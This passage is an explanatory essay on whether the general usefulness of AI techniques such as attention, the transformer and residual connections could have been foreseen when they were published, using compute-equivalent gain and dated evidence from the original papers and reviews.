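# Predicting which narrow-task AI techniques will become general capability multipliers

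## What a general capability multiplier is, and what counts as foreseeing one

A general capability multiplier is a technique that improves the performance of AI systems, or cuts their cost, across many kinds of task, not only the one it was invented for. Several important multipliers were invented to solve narrow problems. Researchers developed attention, which lets a program pick out the relevant parts of its input, for translating English sentences into French. Others designed residual connections, which let a signal skip some of a program's internal steps, for classifying photographs. Most large AI systems now use both.

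To act on the attention mechanism before it spread, a safety reviewer would have had to notice it in a 2014 machine translation paper, among many other papers that changed very little. Whether anyone could have done so depends on what outsiders could see at the time, and on what "general" and "large" mean when applied to a technique.

### Some basic terms

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The parameters are arranged in layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. To train the network, a computer runs it on examples, measures the error in its output as a number called the loss, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that number. For a language model, the loss reflects how badly the network predicted the next piece of text. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items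 with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. The best-known kind is the LSTM. Recurrent networks were the usual choice for language until the transformer, a 2017 design based on attention, replaced them.

Researchers count computation in FLOP, or floating point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. FLOP is often used to measure how much computing a training run used, according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training takes about six operations per parameter for each piece of training text. A network with 6.7 billion parameters and 100 billion pieces of text therefore needs about 4×10^21 FLOP, which is modest by current standards.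 The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, 25,000 times as much, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

### Breadth and compute-equivalent gain

Two separate measures describe a multiplier. One is breadth, the number of distinct kinds of task in which the technique becomes standard. Translating into French and translating into German count as the same kind of task, but recognising objects in photographs is a different kind. Where to draw these lines is partly a matter of judgement. Breadth depends on adoption, so a successful demonstration on a second task doesn't increase it unless people go on using the technique there. A reviewer can therefore only predict breadth, not measure it, on the day a paper appears.

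Compute-equivalent gain expresses the size of an improvement in terms of training computation. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare techniques that researchers had tested on different benchmarks, since a ten-point gain on a mathematics test is not equivalent to a ten-point gain on a general-knowledge test. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general definition. If the old method reaches some level of performance with an amount of computation C, and the new method reaches the same level with C/f(C), the compute-equivalent gain is f(C).

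If the old method needs 4×10^21 FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 10^21, the gain is a factor of 4.

The gain is written as a function of C because it may change with the amount of computation. In their experiments with small networks, Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 7.9 to 29 as they lowered the target loss. When a gain is scale-dependent in this way, its size also depends on how it is measured. Davidson and colleagues fix the new method's budget and ask how much computation the old method would need to catch up. Their measure agrees with the first calculation when the gain is the same at every scale, but not when the gain grows with scale. In the example above, the new method with the full 4×10^21 FLOP might do as well as the old one with 2.4×10^22, which is a gain of 6, whereas the first calculation gave 4 for the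 same budget.

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the same idea under another name. Its *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the progress between two models in terms of "effective compute", the factor by which developers would have had to scale up computation to match the better model without new algorithms.

A technique can produce a large gain on one task without improving many others. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the training computation, because extra computation tends to improve performance on many tasks. Teaching a language model to use a calculator improves its arithmetic and little else. Prompting a model to reason step by step helps on a much wider range of problems, though it helps most in mathematics and reasoning.

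The estimated gain can also depend heavily on the test used to measure it. For a language model trained further on carefully cleaned scientific papers, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of about 5 on grade-school word problems and about 1,700 on a much harder mathematics test. They consider some of their estimates of this kind implausibly high. An estimate can be inflated when extra computation barely helps the old method on the chosen task, because almost any improvement then looks enormous. If the old method can never reach the new one's performance, the gain is undefined.

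The choice of old method matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gain from one series of increasingly large models against two baselines. The gain grew by about 63 percent a year against the LSTM but did not grow against an ordinary transformer.

Counting operations misses some benefits. Gundlach and colleagues mention changes that make training more stable or let the same arithmetic finish sooner on real chips. A technique that makes an untrainable network trainable can matter a great deal even if its measured gain is small or undefined, so a low figure is weak grounds for dismissing it.

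### How laboratories talk about multipliers

AI companies use much the same quantity. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls it a "compute multiplier" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay about a Chinese company that had trained strong models cheaply. With a multiplier of 2, a developer can spend $5 million to reach a score on a coding task that used to require $10 million. Amodei writes that every leading company regularly finds such multipliers, often small ones of about 1.2, sometimes ones of about 2, and occasionally one of about 10.

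These are an executive's round numbers, not backed by a list of techniques, and they cover only the size of the multipliers. They are still decent evidence that laboratories sort their discoveries by how much computation each one is worth, and that big multipliers are rare even among ideas good enough to keep.

Companies also keep multipliers secret. In a 2023 interview on the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, Amodei said that Anthropic tells only those who need to know about any given multiplier, and that some of the secrets of training a model are "like a one line equation". The company was still secretive when METR examined how fast its research was speeding up, and it redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's stated aim of removing confidential information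 "that could accelerate other AI developers". A reviewer who reads only published papers will therefore miss some multipliers.

### Why safety reviewers care

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. Better chips and algorithms cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that everyone gets more from the budget they already have. A technique with a gain of 4 would let a group with a quarter of the leader's computation match the leader's last model, while the leader moved on to a better one. Amodei writes that companies put the savings into smarter models instead of spending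 less, which supports the performance effect.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous abilities, such as finding ways to break into computer systems or helping design biological weapons, will probably appear first at the biggest spenders and then spread. A general multiplier speeds up both steps. Its inventors may not see either effect, because people who publish a translation method test it on translation.

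Davidson and colleagues studied techniques that developers apply to a model after its main training, typically for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. A safety test run before such a technique exists may underestimate what the model can do later. They suggest a "safety buffer", which means introducing protective measures at a capability level below the one evaluators currently consider hazardous.

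No one can take back a published method, either. Pilz and colleagues call it irreversible proliferation when a company releases a model's parameters, because the company loses all control over the copies. This applies at least as well to an idea that fits on one line. But an idea is of little use without chips and skilled people, and Gundlach and colleagues argue that when gains grow with scale, developers with large budgets get far more out of a new algorithm than small ones do. In that case, publication mostly strengthens developers who are already strong, and the access effect is weaker than the headline gain suggests.

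### Three grades of foresight

It is easy to say of any famous paper that people should have foreseen its impact. To make that claim testable, we can give each technique one of three grades, based only on what was public on the day it appeared.

A technique's generality was *stated* if its authors wrote in the paper that the method would work well beyond the task they had tested. The statement is weak if it is only a vague closing hope about future applications, and strong if it names a second field and gives a reason to expect success there.

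A technique's general usefulness was *inferable* if the authors didn't claim it but an informed outsider could have concluded it from the paper and what was publicly known at the time. Anyone who assigns this grade should be able to cite dated evidence. For example, the method may not depend on anything specific to its task, or researchers in other fields may have already been complaining about the obstacle it removed.

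A technique was *latent* if its generality became visible only after some later change, such as faster chips, larger datasets, or a second method that made the first one practical. Only stated and inferable techniques were foreseeable at publication, even if the generality of latent ones looks obvious now.

Breadth and size need separate grades because a person can foresee one without the other. Authors may say that their method suits any kind of sequence without knowing whether it will save a tenth of the computation or nine tenths. A reviewer may see a large saving in translation without suspecting that the method could also be useful in image recognition.

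Size is probably the more misleading of the two. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation can look modest in small experiments if its gains grow with scale, and they raise the possibility that some methods hurt performance in small models but improve it in large ones. Davidson and colleagues note that, in practice, many techniques start to work only once a model is big enough. Small models struggled to learn tool use, for example. Even a cautious reviewer who tested such a technique on a small model would have concluded that it wasn't a general capability multiplier.

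Testing at several scales and extrapolating the trend helps, but the extrapolation is sensitive to its inputs. Gundlach and colleagues used this method to estimate that training efficiency improved about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. They then made the difference between how steeply transformers and LSTMs improve with computation 25 percent larger or smaller. Even with the curves fixed to their measured results at small scale, the estimate ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

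### Hindsight and selection

Dated evidence guards against hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overrate how predictable it was. Someone who knows what became of attention will easily find hints of it in the 2014 paper. A reader in 2014 also had hundreds of rival papers with hints of their own.

Studying only successful techniques creates a separate problem, selection bias, which careful dating does not remove. Suppose that five out of six successful techniques were simple to describe and came with results on more than one dataset. If fifty out of sixty forgotten techniques from the same years also had those features, the proportion is identical and the features predict nothing. Likewise, "stated" is an informative grade only if authors made grand claims less often about techniques that were later forgotten.

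Published numbers are also skewed in favor of the methods they describe. Davidson and colleagues observe that researchers may be tempted to choose benchmarks that flatter their method, and are more likely to report a comparison against extra computation when it makes the method look good. At publication, a reviewer sees flattering figures both for techniques that will spread and for those that won't. Any sign of generality in a famous paper therefore has to be checked against promising techniques from the same period that did not spread.

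## Attention: from machine translation to most kinds of data

In 2014, three researchers added attention to a recurrent network so that it could translate long sentences. In 2017, a team at Google dropped the recurrent network and built a translation system, the transformer, around attention alone. Readers of the first paper had much less evidence that attention would spread to other kinds of data than readers of the second, so the two cases need separate grades.

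### One vector for a whole sentence

In 2014, the standard translation programs were phrase-based systems, which combine many small parts that engineers tune separately. Neural networks had only recently become practical for language. Gundersen writes in *A History of Large Language Models* that in 2010 the leading method in practice was still the n-gram, which predicts a word from the few words before it.

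The new neural systems had an encoder and a decoder, usually both recurrent networks. The encoder compressed the source sentence into one vector, a list of numbers that was the same length for a five-word sentence as for a fifty-word one. The decoder produced the translation word by word, using only that vector and the words it had already produced. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed-length vector was a bottleneck. Cho and others had already shown that translations got rapidly worse as sentences got longer.

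They kept a separate vector for every source word. The encoder processes the sentence in both directions and joins the two memories at each word, so each vector describes a word and its surroundings. Before writing each new word, the decoder computes how much each vector matters for that word.

Suppose the source sentence is "the black cat". The decoder has written "le" and must now produce "chat". A small neural network takes the decoder's current memory and the vector for one source word, and returns a score. It might give "cat" a score of 2, "black" 1 and "the" 0. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their sum, 11.11. The weights are about 0.67 for "cat", 0.24 for "black" and 0.09 for "the".

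Finally, the decoder multiplies each word's vector by its weight and adds up the results. If the first number in the three vectors is 3 for "cat", 1 for "black" and 0 for "the", the first number in the weighted average is about 2.2. The decoder uses this average, its own memory and the previous word to choose the next word, and then computes new scores for the word after that. In symbols, if e_ij is the score of source word j when the decoder writes word i, and h_j is that source word's vector, then

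α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)  and  c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

where α_ij is the weight and c_i is the weighted average.

Because softmax is smooth, a small change in a score causes a small change in the loss. Ordinary training can therefore adjust the scoring network along with the rest of the model, and nobody has to label which English word corresponds to which French one. Almost all the weight can still go to one word. If the score for "cat" rose to 5, for example, its weight would be 0.98.

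### Results in 2014

Bahdanau and his co-authors trained their attention system and an ordinary encoder–decoder on the same 348 million words of English–French data, then tested both on 3,003 new sentences. They measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a program's output matches human translations. When they trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score from 17.82 to 26.75. The attention system scored 21.50 even when trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, which was still higher than the ordinary system's score after training on sentences of up to 50.

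The ordinary system's score fell sharply as sentences got longer. The attention system trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no decline, even on sentences of 50 words or more. In one long test sentence, a doctor admits patients "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The ordinary system translated the beginning well, but then wrote in French that the decision depended on his state of health.

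The new method was still not the best translator available. Even after much longer training, it scored 28.45 on the full test, against 33.30 for Moses, a standard phrase-based system. It narrowly beat Moses, 36.15 to 35.63, only on sentences with no words outside its 30,000-word vocabulary. Moses also used another 418 million words of text, so Bahdanau and colleagues had good reason to be pleased, but a reviewer looking for a dramatic result would have seen a promising method that still trailed an existing system on the full test.

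### What a reader could have known in 2014

"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" calls its system RNNsearch and doesn't claim that its method is general. Its abstract, introduction and experiments are about translation, and the abstract doesn't contain the word "attention".

A careful reader could still have predicted part of this, namely that attention would help with other tasks that turn one sequence into another. Attention computes a weighted average of vectors, which don't have to represent words. Any encoder–decoder that squeezed a long input into one vector had the same bottleneck. Alex Graves had also published a related method in 2013 for a network that generates handwriting, in which a soft window slides along the text as the network writes it. The prediction would soon have come true. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, with Jan Chorowski, published first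 results in speech recognition in December 2014, and a group that included Cho and Bengio applied attention to captioning photographs in February 2015.

It was much harder to predict that attention could replace the recurrent network and become the main operation in a model. In an email that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made public in December 2024, Bahdanau writes that he "did not have the foresight" to see attention as a core operation. Yet he also calls the idea of attention nearly obvious, and thinks others would soon have found it if his group had not.

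Others found it within weeks. In October 2014, Graves and colleagues published the Neural Turing Machine, a network that uses the same kind of weighted average to read from a memory, and trained it to copy and sort lists. The same month, Jason Weston and colleagues published Memory Networks, which answer questions by looking up stored sentences. Their first version used a similar mechanism but picked the best match instead of averaging.

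Bahdanau's two remarks are compatible, since the importance of an idea can be hard to judge even when the idea is easy to think of. He made the "nearly obvious" remark in hindsight, so it deserves some discount. The independent discoveries are better evidence because they have dates. A reviewer who read the translation paper on 1 September 2014 had evidence of only one application. By the end of October, three groups were using closely related operations for translation, simple algorithms and question answering. Waiting two months would have made the breadth much easier to see, but by then it would have been too late to keep the idea private. Withholding the first paper would probably have gained only a few weeks anyway.

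So attention's usefulness for other sequence tasks was inferable in 2014, but its later role at the centre of nearly every large model was latent. ICLR accepted the paper in 2015 and made it runner-up for the conference's Test of Time award ten years later. The award citation mentions the paper's influence "far beyond machine translation" (ICLR, 2025). First place went to Adam, a training method that is also very widely used.

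### What the transformer changed

By 2017 attention was common in language systems, but almost always as an addition to a recurrent network. The recurrence had become the main limitation. A recurrent network cannot process the tenth word until it has finished the ninth, so it makes poor use of the chips that train neural networks, which are fast because they perform many multiplications at once. Information from a distant word also has to pass through every step in between, and can be lost along the way.

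*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) kept the weighted average and discarded the recurrence. Its design, the transformer, lets every word in a sentence draw directly on every other word. A Google blog post by one of the paper's authors, *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". To determine which kind of bank this is, a recurrent network has to carry "bank" forward in memory until it reaches "river". A transformer can do it in a single step, by giving "river" a large weight when it computes the new vector for "bank". This is called self-attention because the weighted words belong to the same sequence as the word whose vector is being computed.

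The 2014 system used each source word's vector twice, first to compute a score and then in the weighted average. The transformer uses separate vectors for these steps. It multiplies each word's vector by three different tables of learned numbers to produce three vectors, the query, key and value. To find how much word A should draw on word B, it takes the dot product of A's query and B's key, multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For example, a query of (1, 2) and a key of (2, 0) give a score of 1×2 + 2×0 = 2. Softmax turns the scores into weights as before, and the network uses them to average the values.

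If we stack all the queries into a table Q, the keys into K and the values into V, the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where d_k is the number of entries in each key. The division keeps the scores in a useful range. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. The transformer used keys with 64 entries, so typical scores would be about 8 in size, and dividing by √64 = 8 brings them back to about 1. Without it, the scores 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example might be 16, 8 and 0, and softmax would give the first word more than 99.9 percent of the weight. Training would then barely be able to adjust the scores, because small changes in them would have almost no effect.

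The 2014 scoring network would have worked here too, but Vaswani and colleagues chose the dot product because computers can calculate it for all pairs of words in one matrix multiplication, for which very fast code already existed.

One weighted average can blur together several kinds of relationship, such as which noun a pronoun refers to and which verb a noun belongs with. The transformer so runs eight smaller attention operations, called heads, side by side, each with its own queries, keys and values, and combines their outputs. With the same amount of computation, translation quality was 0.9 BLEU lower with one head than with eight, and 0.4 BLEU lower with 32.

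The averaging ignores word order, so the designers added a pattern of numbers to each word's vector to mark its position. They also blocked the decoder from using words it had not yet generated. After each attention step, an ordinary small network processes each position. Residual connections and layer normalization, two earlier inventions, keep the deep stack of layers trainable. The encoder and decoder have six layers each.

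Self-attention compares every word with every other, so for n words and vectors of length d, one layer needs on the order of n²d operations, against nd² for a recurrent layer. With 50 words and vectors of 512 numbers, this is about 1.3 million operations for self-attention and 13 million for the recurrent layer. With 5,000 words, self-attention needs ten times more operations than the recurrent layer. The sentences being translated in 2017 were short enough for this not to matter, but researchers designed most of the transformer's later rivals to reduce this computation.

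### Translation scores and training costs

Google's team trained two sizes of transformer on one machine with eight graphics processors, the base model for 12 hours and the big one for three and a half days. The paper compares them with Google's own recurrent system (GNMT), a convolutional network from Facebook (ConvS2S), and a recurrent network with many specialised parts (MoE). An ensemble is a group of models whose outputs are combined to produce each translation.

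| System | English–German BLEU | Training FLOP | English–French BLEU | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3×10^19 | 39.92 | 1.4×10^20 |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 9.6×10^18 | 40.46 | 1.5×10^20 |
| MoE | 26.03 | 2.0×10^19 | 40.56 | 1.2×10^20 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7×10^19 | 41.29 | 1.2×10^21 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3×10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3×10^18 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3×10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3×10^19 |

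These figures allow a rough estimate of the compute-equivalent gain at publication. In German, the base transformer beat the single ConvS2S model with about a third of the computation, the MoE model with a sixth, and the ensemble with less than a twentieth. The gain was therefore at least a factor of 3, 6 or 23, depending on the baseline. In French, the base model scored worse than all the older systems, so its results can't be used to estimate the gain. The paper gives the big model's French score as 41.8 in the abstract but 41.0 in the discussion of results. The lower figure would beat every earlier single model, but not the best ensemble.

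Vaswani and colleagues also tested their model on constituency parsing, which means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. With little tuning and only about 40,000 training sentences, it scored 91.3 out of 100, against 91.7 for the best specialised parser in the same conditions. With millions of extra sentences, it reached 92.7. Recurrent encoder–decoders had done poorly at parsing when training data was scarce, so these results were evidence that the design could do more than translate, although both tasks involved sentences.

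### From text to images, speech and proteins

After translation, transformers spread first to language modelling. In June 2018 OpenAI released GPT, a transformer trained on a large collection of books to predict the next word, which could then be adapted to many language tasks. Google followed with BERT in October and began using it in search the next year. By 2020, when OpenAI published the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the transformer was the normal choice for large language models.

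Progress elsewhere was less even. "Image Transformer", published in February 2018 by several of the original transformer researchers, described a model that generated small pictures, and Chinese researchers published a transformer for speech recognition that spring. But convolutional networks, which combine each patch of an image with its neighbours, remained the standard for recognising photographs until Google's Vision Transformer appeared in October 2020. It cuts an image into small squares and treats them like words. It did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about 1.3 million images, but matched or beat them when trained on about 300 million.

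In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which relies heavily on attention, won by a wide margin a competition to predict the shapes of proteins. DeepMind published the method in July 2021. In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, an ordinary transformer for speech recognition trained on 680,000 hours of recordings. Transformers produced leading results in text, images and proteins within about three and a half years of the 2017 paper.

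The image result suggests that small tests can miss how broadly a technique applies. A reviewer who had tried a transformer on a standard set of photographs in 2017 would probably have concluded that it was a language method, because its usefulness in vision depended on an amount of data that few groups had.

### What a reader could have known in 2017

The conclusion of "Attention Is All You Need" announces plans to apply the transformer to "input and output modalities other than text", including images, audio and video. The plan is specific, but the paper gives no positive reason to expect it to succeed. It mentions only the obstacle that such inputs are large, and suggests restricting attention to nearby positions. The paper's parsing experiment supports a claim about language and little else.

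The sentence about future work seems to have been more than a formality. In 2016 Jakob Uszkoreit, Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin had written a design document titled "Transformers: Iterative Self-Attention and Processing for Various Tasks", so they were aiming at generality before they had a good translation result. Uszkoreit has since said that the team agonised over the sentence, and Vaswani remembers telling a colleague, shortly before the deadline, that the method would go beyond translation. But the document was internal and the recollections came years later, so neither could have helped an outsider in June 2017.

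Even people inside Google disagreed about the transformer's potential. Mat Kelcey, who heard about the project from a colleague working on it, doubted that it would work. Around the time of publication, Noam Shazeer proposed to executives that Google abandon its search index and train a huge transformer instead. His co-author Łukasz Kaiser thought the idea was ridiculous. If people with full access to the code could differ this much, no outside reader had reason to be very confident about how large the effect would be.

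The public evidence improved quickly. On 31 August, less than three months after the paper appeared, Uszkoreit wrote that the team had "already started applying it" to images and video. He gave no results, but a reviewer could now tell that the team was acting on its claim. He also wrote that the transformer suited modern hardware much better than its predecessors did and could train up to ten times faster, an advantage not specific to language.

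Expert readers responded mainly to the translation results. NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the paper, has published its three reviews. The first reviewer, who spent a lot of time reimplementing the system, called the paper "a clear accept", reported that many people were already trying to reproduce it, and predicted a significant impact on language processing "almost instantly". The reviewer also mentioned the parsing results. They said none of the underlying techniques was strikingly novel in itself, but credited the authors with combining them and getting the details right. They did not suggest that the method might work on anything except language.

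The second reviewer praised an "entirely novel architecture", its shorter training time and its translation scores, but said the paper needed a formal definition of multi-head attention, significance tests, and a separate test on long sentences to support the claim about distant words. The reviewer didn't mention other tasks, not even parsing. The third reviewer, in a few lines, described the work as an approach to machine translation, found it clear and useful, and hoped for a longer version. This reviewer didn't discuss generality either.

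One reviewer in three looked beyond translation, and none looked beyond language. They shouldn't be faulted for this, because the conference had asked them whether the paper deserved acceptance, not what it would lead to. But the omission suggests that ordinary peer review won't produce such warnings unless someone asks for them.

Sasha Rush, a Cornell computer scientist who wrote a widely read guide to the transformer, had a similar experience. He told Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, that the transformer's value for translation was immediately obvious but he could not have foreseen its importance in the rest of machine learning.

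In 2017, then, "Attention Is All You Need" stated the transformer's generality strongly for language and weakly for other kinds of data. An alert outsider could have strengthened the case by noticing that the design was fast on existing chips and assumed very little about its input. But the same outsider would have flagged other papers on the same grounds. ByteNet in 2016 and ConvS2S in May 2017 also set out to remove the slow sequential steps and reported strong translation results, yet neither became the basis of most AI systems. On paper, the transformer differed from them by achieving a better score with less computation and by including one extra experiment. Those differences would have justified a closer look, but hardly a forecast that it would take over image recognition and protein science, because the size of its effect at large scale was still latent.

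### The wager on 2027

Rush later made a public bet with Jonathan Frankle, a machine learning researcher then at Harvard, that another design would overtake the transformer by 1 January 2027. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still holds the state of the art in "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing" on that date, according to the terms reproduced in *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market about the bet.

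Rush made the bet partly because of S4, a state-space model. Such models carry a compact memory along the sequence, much as recurrent networks do, so the computation they need grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to its square. He had also been preparing a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and had concluded that the core design had not changed in any important way. By October 2022 he already expected to lose. He told Potts that very large training runs take years of planning, which makes people unwilling to risk a new design, and that chipmakers would build hardware around transformers, making alternatives even harder to explore.

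If he is right, some of the transformer's breadth comes from its own success, and even careful readers in 2017 could not have foreseen it. Rush also doubts that a design is the cleverest just because it runs fastest on current chips. The abstract of *Do we need Attention?*, a 2023 MLSys talk inspired by the bet, treats it as an open question whether self-attention itself explains the success of large language models.

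Forecasters have favoured Frankle. Traders on Manifold have put the chance of a transformer win at 64 percent. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, 19 forecasters put it at 98 percent in answer to a nearly identical question opened in 2024. One Manifold trader gave up a bet against transformers because they thought researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

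With less than a month to go, Frankle looks very likely to win. *Transformers or Not?*, a June 2026 newsletter article from TheSequence, calls the transformer "the reference architecture for serious AI" and attributes its position to how smoothly it improves with more data and computation, rather than to elegant design.

The transformer's weak point is still the amount of computation and memory that long inputs require. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach cites a proof that attention's computation must grow with the square of the input's length unless a basic conjecture in complexity theory is false. He also estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 320 gigabytes of memory just to keep track of a text of a million tokens (words or pieces of words).

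Most of the competition to the pure transformer now comes from hybrids, which keep some attention layers and replace the others with layers that have a fixed-size memory. The podcast episode *LLM Architecture in 2026* highlights Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, whose computing requirements grow almost in proportion to the length of the text. The fixed-size memory brings back a version of the 2014 bottleneck, and the remaining attention layers are meant to compensate for it.

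Hybrids could also complicate the bet. A commenter on Manifold asked Rush about mixtures of experts, models that send each piece of text through only some of their parts, and reported that he counts them as transformers if those parts are transformers. Another commenter asked about hybrids and got no ruling. If a hybrid led most benchmarks on 1 January, the two men would have to decide how much attention a model needs to be "Transformer-like".

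## Residual connections: from image recognition to nearly all deep networks

The transformer and nearly all its hybrid rivals rely on residual connections, which four researchers at Microsoft introduced in December 2015. They predicted that the idea would spread, and gave better evidence for this than either attention paper offered. A group in Switzerland had published a similar method seven months earlier.

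### Why deeper networks got worse

By 2015 the best image classifiers had between 16 and 30 layers, and adding layers had usually helped. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) examined the effect of adding more layers to "plain" networks, in which each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs, a plain network with 56 layers did worse than one with 20.

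The 56-layer network had a higher error than the 20-layer one even on the examples it trained on. Overfitting, the obvious explanation, would not cause this. An overfitted network memorises its training examples, so it has a low error on them but does badly on new ones.

The 56-layer network didn't lack capacity either. If we took the trained 20-layer network and added 36 layers that copy their input unchanged, we would have a 56-layer network with the same error. So a solution at least that good exists, but training failed to find it. He and his co-authors called this the degradation problem. On ImageNet, it remained even when they trained for three times as long.

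### Adding the input back

Their remedy was to make copying easy. They grouped the layers into blocks of two or three and added each block's input to its output:

y = F(x) + x

Here x is the list of numbers entering the block, F(x) is what the block's layers compute from it, and y is the block's output. If x is (3, 1) and the ideal output is (3.1, 0.9), the layers only have to produce the difference, (0.1, −0.1), which is called the "residual". To copy x, they only have to produce zeros. The shortcut has no parameters and requires one addition per number.

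He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, gave a mathematical reason for the method's success three months later. Training depends on the gradient, which records how much the loss would change if each number in the network changed slightly. The computer calculates it backwards from the last layer. In a plain network, each layer multiplies the signal by its own factor, so if every factor were 0.8, about one part in 70,000 would be left after 50 layers. With shortcuts, the input to a late block L equals the input to an early block l plus everything that the blocks in between have added. If E is the loss, then

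x_L = x_l + Σ F(x_i)

∂E/∂x_l = ∂E/∂x_L × (1 + ∂/∂x_l Σ F(x_i))

A residual block outputs x + F(x), so its derivative with respect to x is 1 + F′(x). The 1 comes from the added x and carries the gradient back to earlier blocks at full strength, however small F′(x) is.

Multiplying the shortcut by any factor other than 1 disrupts the direct signal. A 110-layer network has 54 blocks, so multiplying x by 0.9 in each would leave only 0.9^54, or about 0.3 percent, of that signal. In the 2016 experiments on CIFAR-10, adding x to F(x) unchanged gave an error of 6.61 percent. Halving both x and F(x) raised it to 12.35 percent. Passing x through a small learned layer gave 12.22 percent, even though that layer could have learned to copy x exactly. The same kind of learned shortcut had slightly helped a 34-layer network on ImageNet, so anyone who tested only at modest depth would have picked the wrong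 design for deeper networks.

Why plain networks fail is less clear. Bela's newspaper article, *AI paper by 4 Chinese paved way for ChatGPT, AlphaGo*, attributes the failure to a learning signal that weakens as it passes through more layers. In 2015, He and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely because their plain networks already used batch normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, and the gradients they measured were of a healthy size. They left the cause to future research, so a reader in December 2015 could see that the method worked but had no settled explanation for why.

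### What the extra depth was worth

On ImageNet, the team tested residual networks with 18 to 152 layers. The errors below are for each network's first guess. VGG-16 is an older network from Oxford.

| Network | Layers | Billion multiply-adds per image | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 16 | 15.3 | 28.07 |
| Plain | 18 | 1.8 | 27.94 |
| Plain | 34 | 3.6 | 28.54 |
| Residual | 18 | 1.8 | 27.88 |
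| Residual | 34 | 3.6 | 25.03 |
| Residual | 50 | 3.8 | 22.85 |
| Residual | 101 | 7.6 | 21.75 |
| Residual | 152 | 11.3 | 21.43 |

Most of the reduction in computation relative to VGG-16 came from design choices other than the shortcuts. The 34-layer residual network beat VGG-16 with less than a quarter of the arithmetic, but the plain 18-layer network, which had no shortcuts, matched VGG-16 with about an eighth. A fair test of the shortcuts compares plain and residual networks of equal depth. At 18 layers, the shortcuts sped up early training but made almost no difference to the final error. At 34 layers, they reduced the final error by 3.5 percentage points.

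The gain from residual connections clearly depends on scale. It is also hard to express as a compute-equivalent gain, because spending more computation on extra plain layers made the results worse. But unlike most papers, this one covered enough depths to show the trend.

An ensemble of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest. Its top five guesses missed the correct label for 3.57 percent of images, compared with 6.66 percent for GoogLeNet, a leading entry from the year before. On CIFAR-10, the researchers trained networks with up to 1,202 layers. The deepest learned its training images almost perfectly but had a test error of 7.93 percent, compared with 6.43 percent for the best 110-layer network, and this time the researchers attributed the higher error to overfitting.

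They also tested residual networks on object detection, in which a program has to locate each object in a picture as well as name it. They replaced the VGG-16 network in an existing detection program with a 101-layer residual network and changed nothing else. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, the score rose from 21.2 to 27.2, a relative gain of 28 percent. Systems built on residual networks also won four other contests that year, in detecting, locating and outlining objects.

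### Highway networks and the dispute over credit

Neural networks used shortcuts before 2015. The encyclopedia article *Residual neural network* mentions a 1988 network by Lang and Witbrock that connected every layer to all later layers. The more important ancestor is the LSTM. It adds new information to its memory instead of overwriting it, and uses learned gates, numbers between 0 and 1, to control what goes in and out. This lets a signal last for many time steps.

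Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, applied the same idea to depth. Each layer of a highway network computes

y = H(x) · T(x) + x · (1 − T(x))

where H(x) is the layer's ordinary output and T(x) is the gate. With the gate at 0, the layer copies its input, and with the gate at 1 it acts like a plain layer. The three researchers started training with the gates nearly closed, so that at first the network mostly copied.

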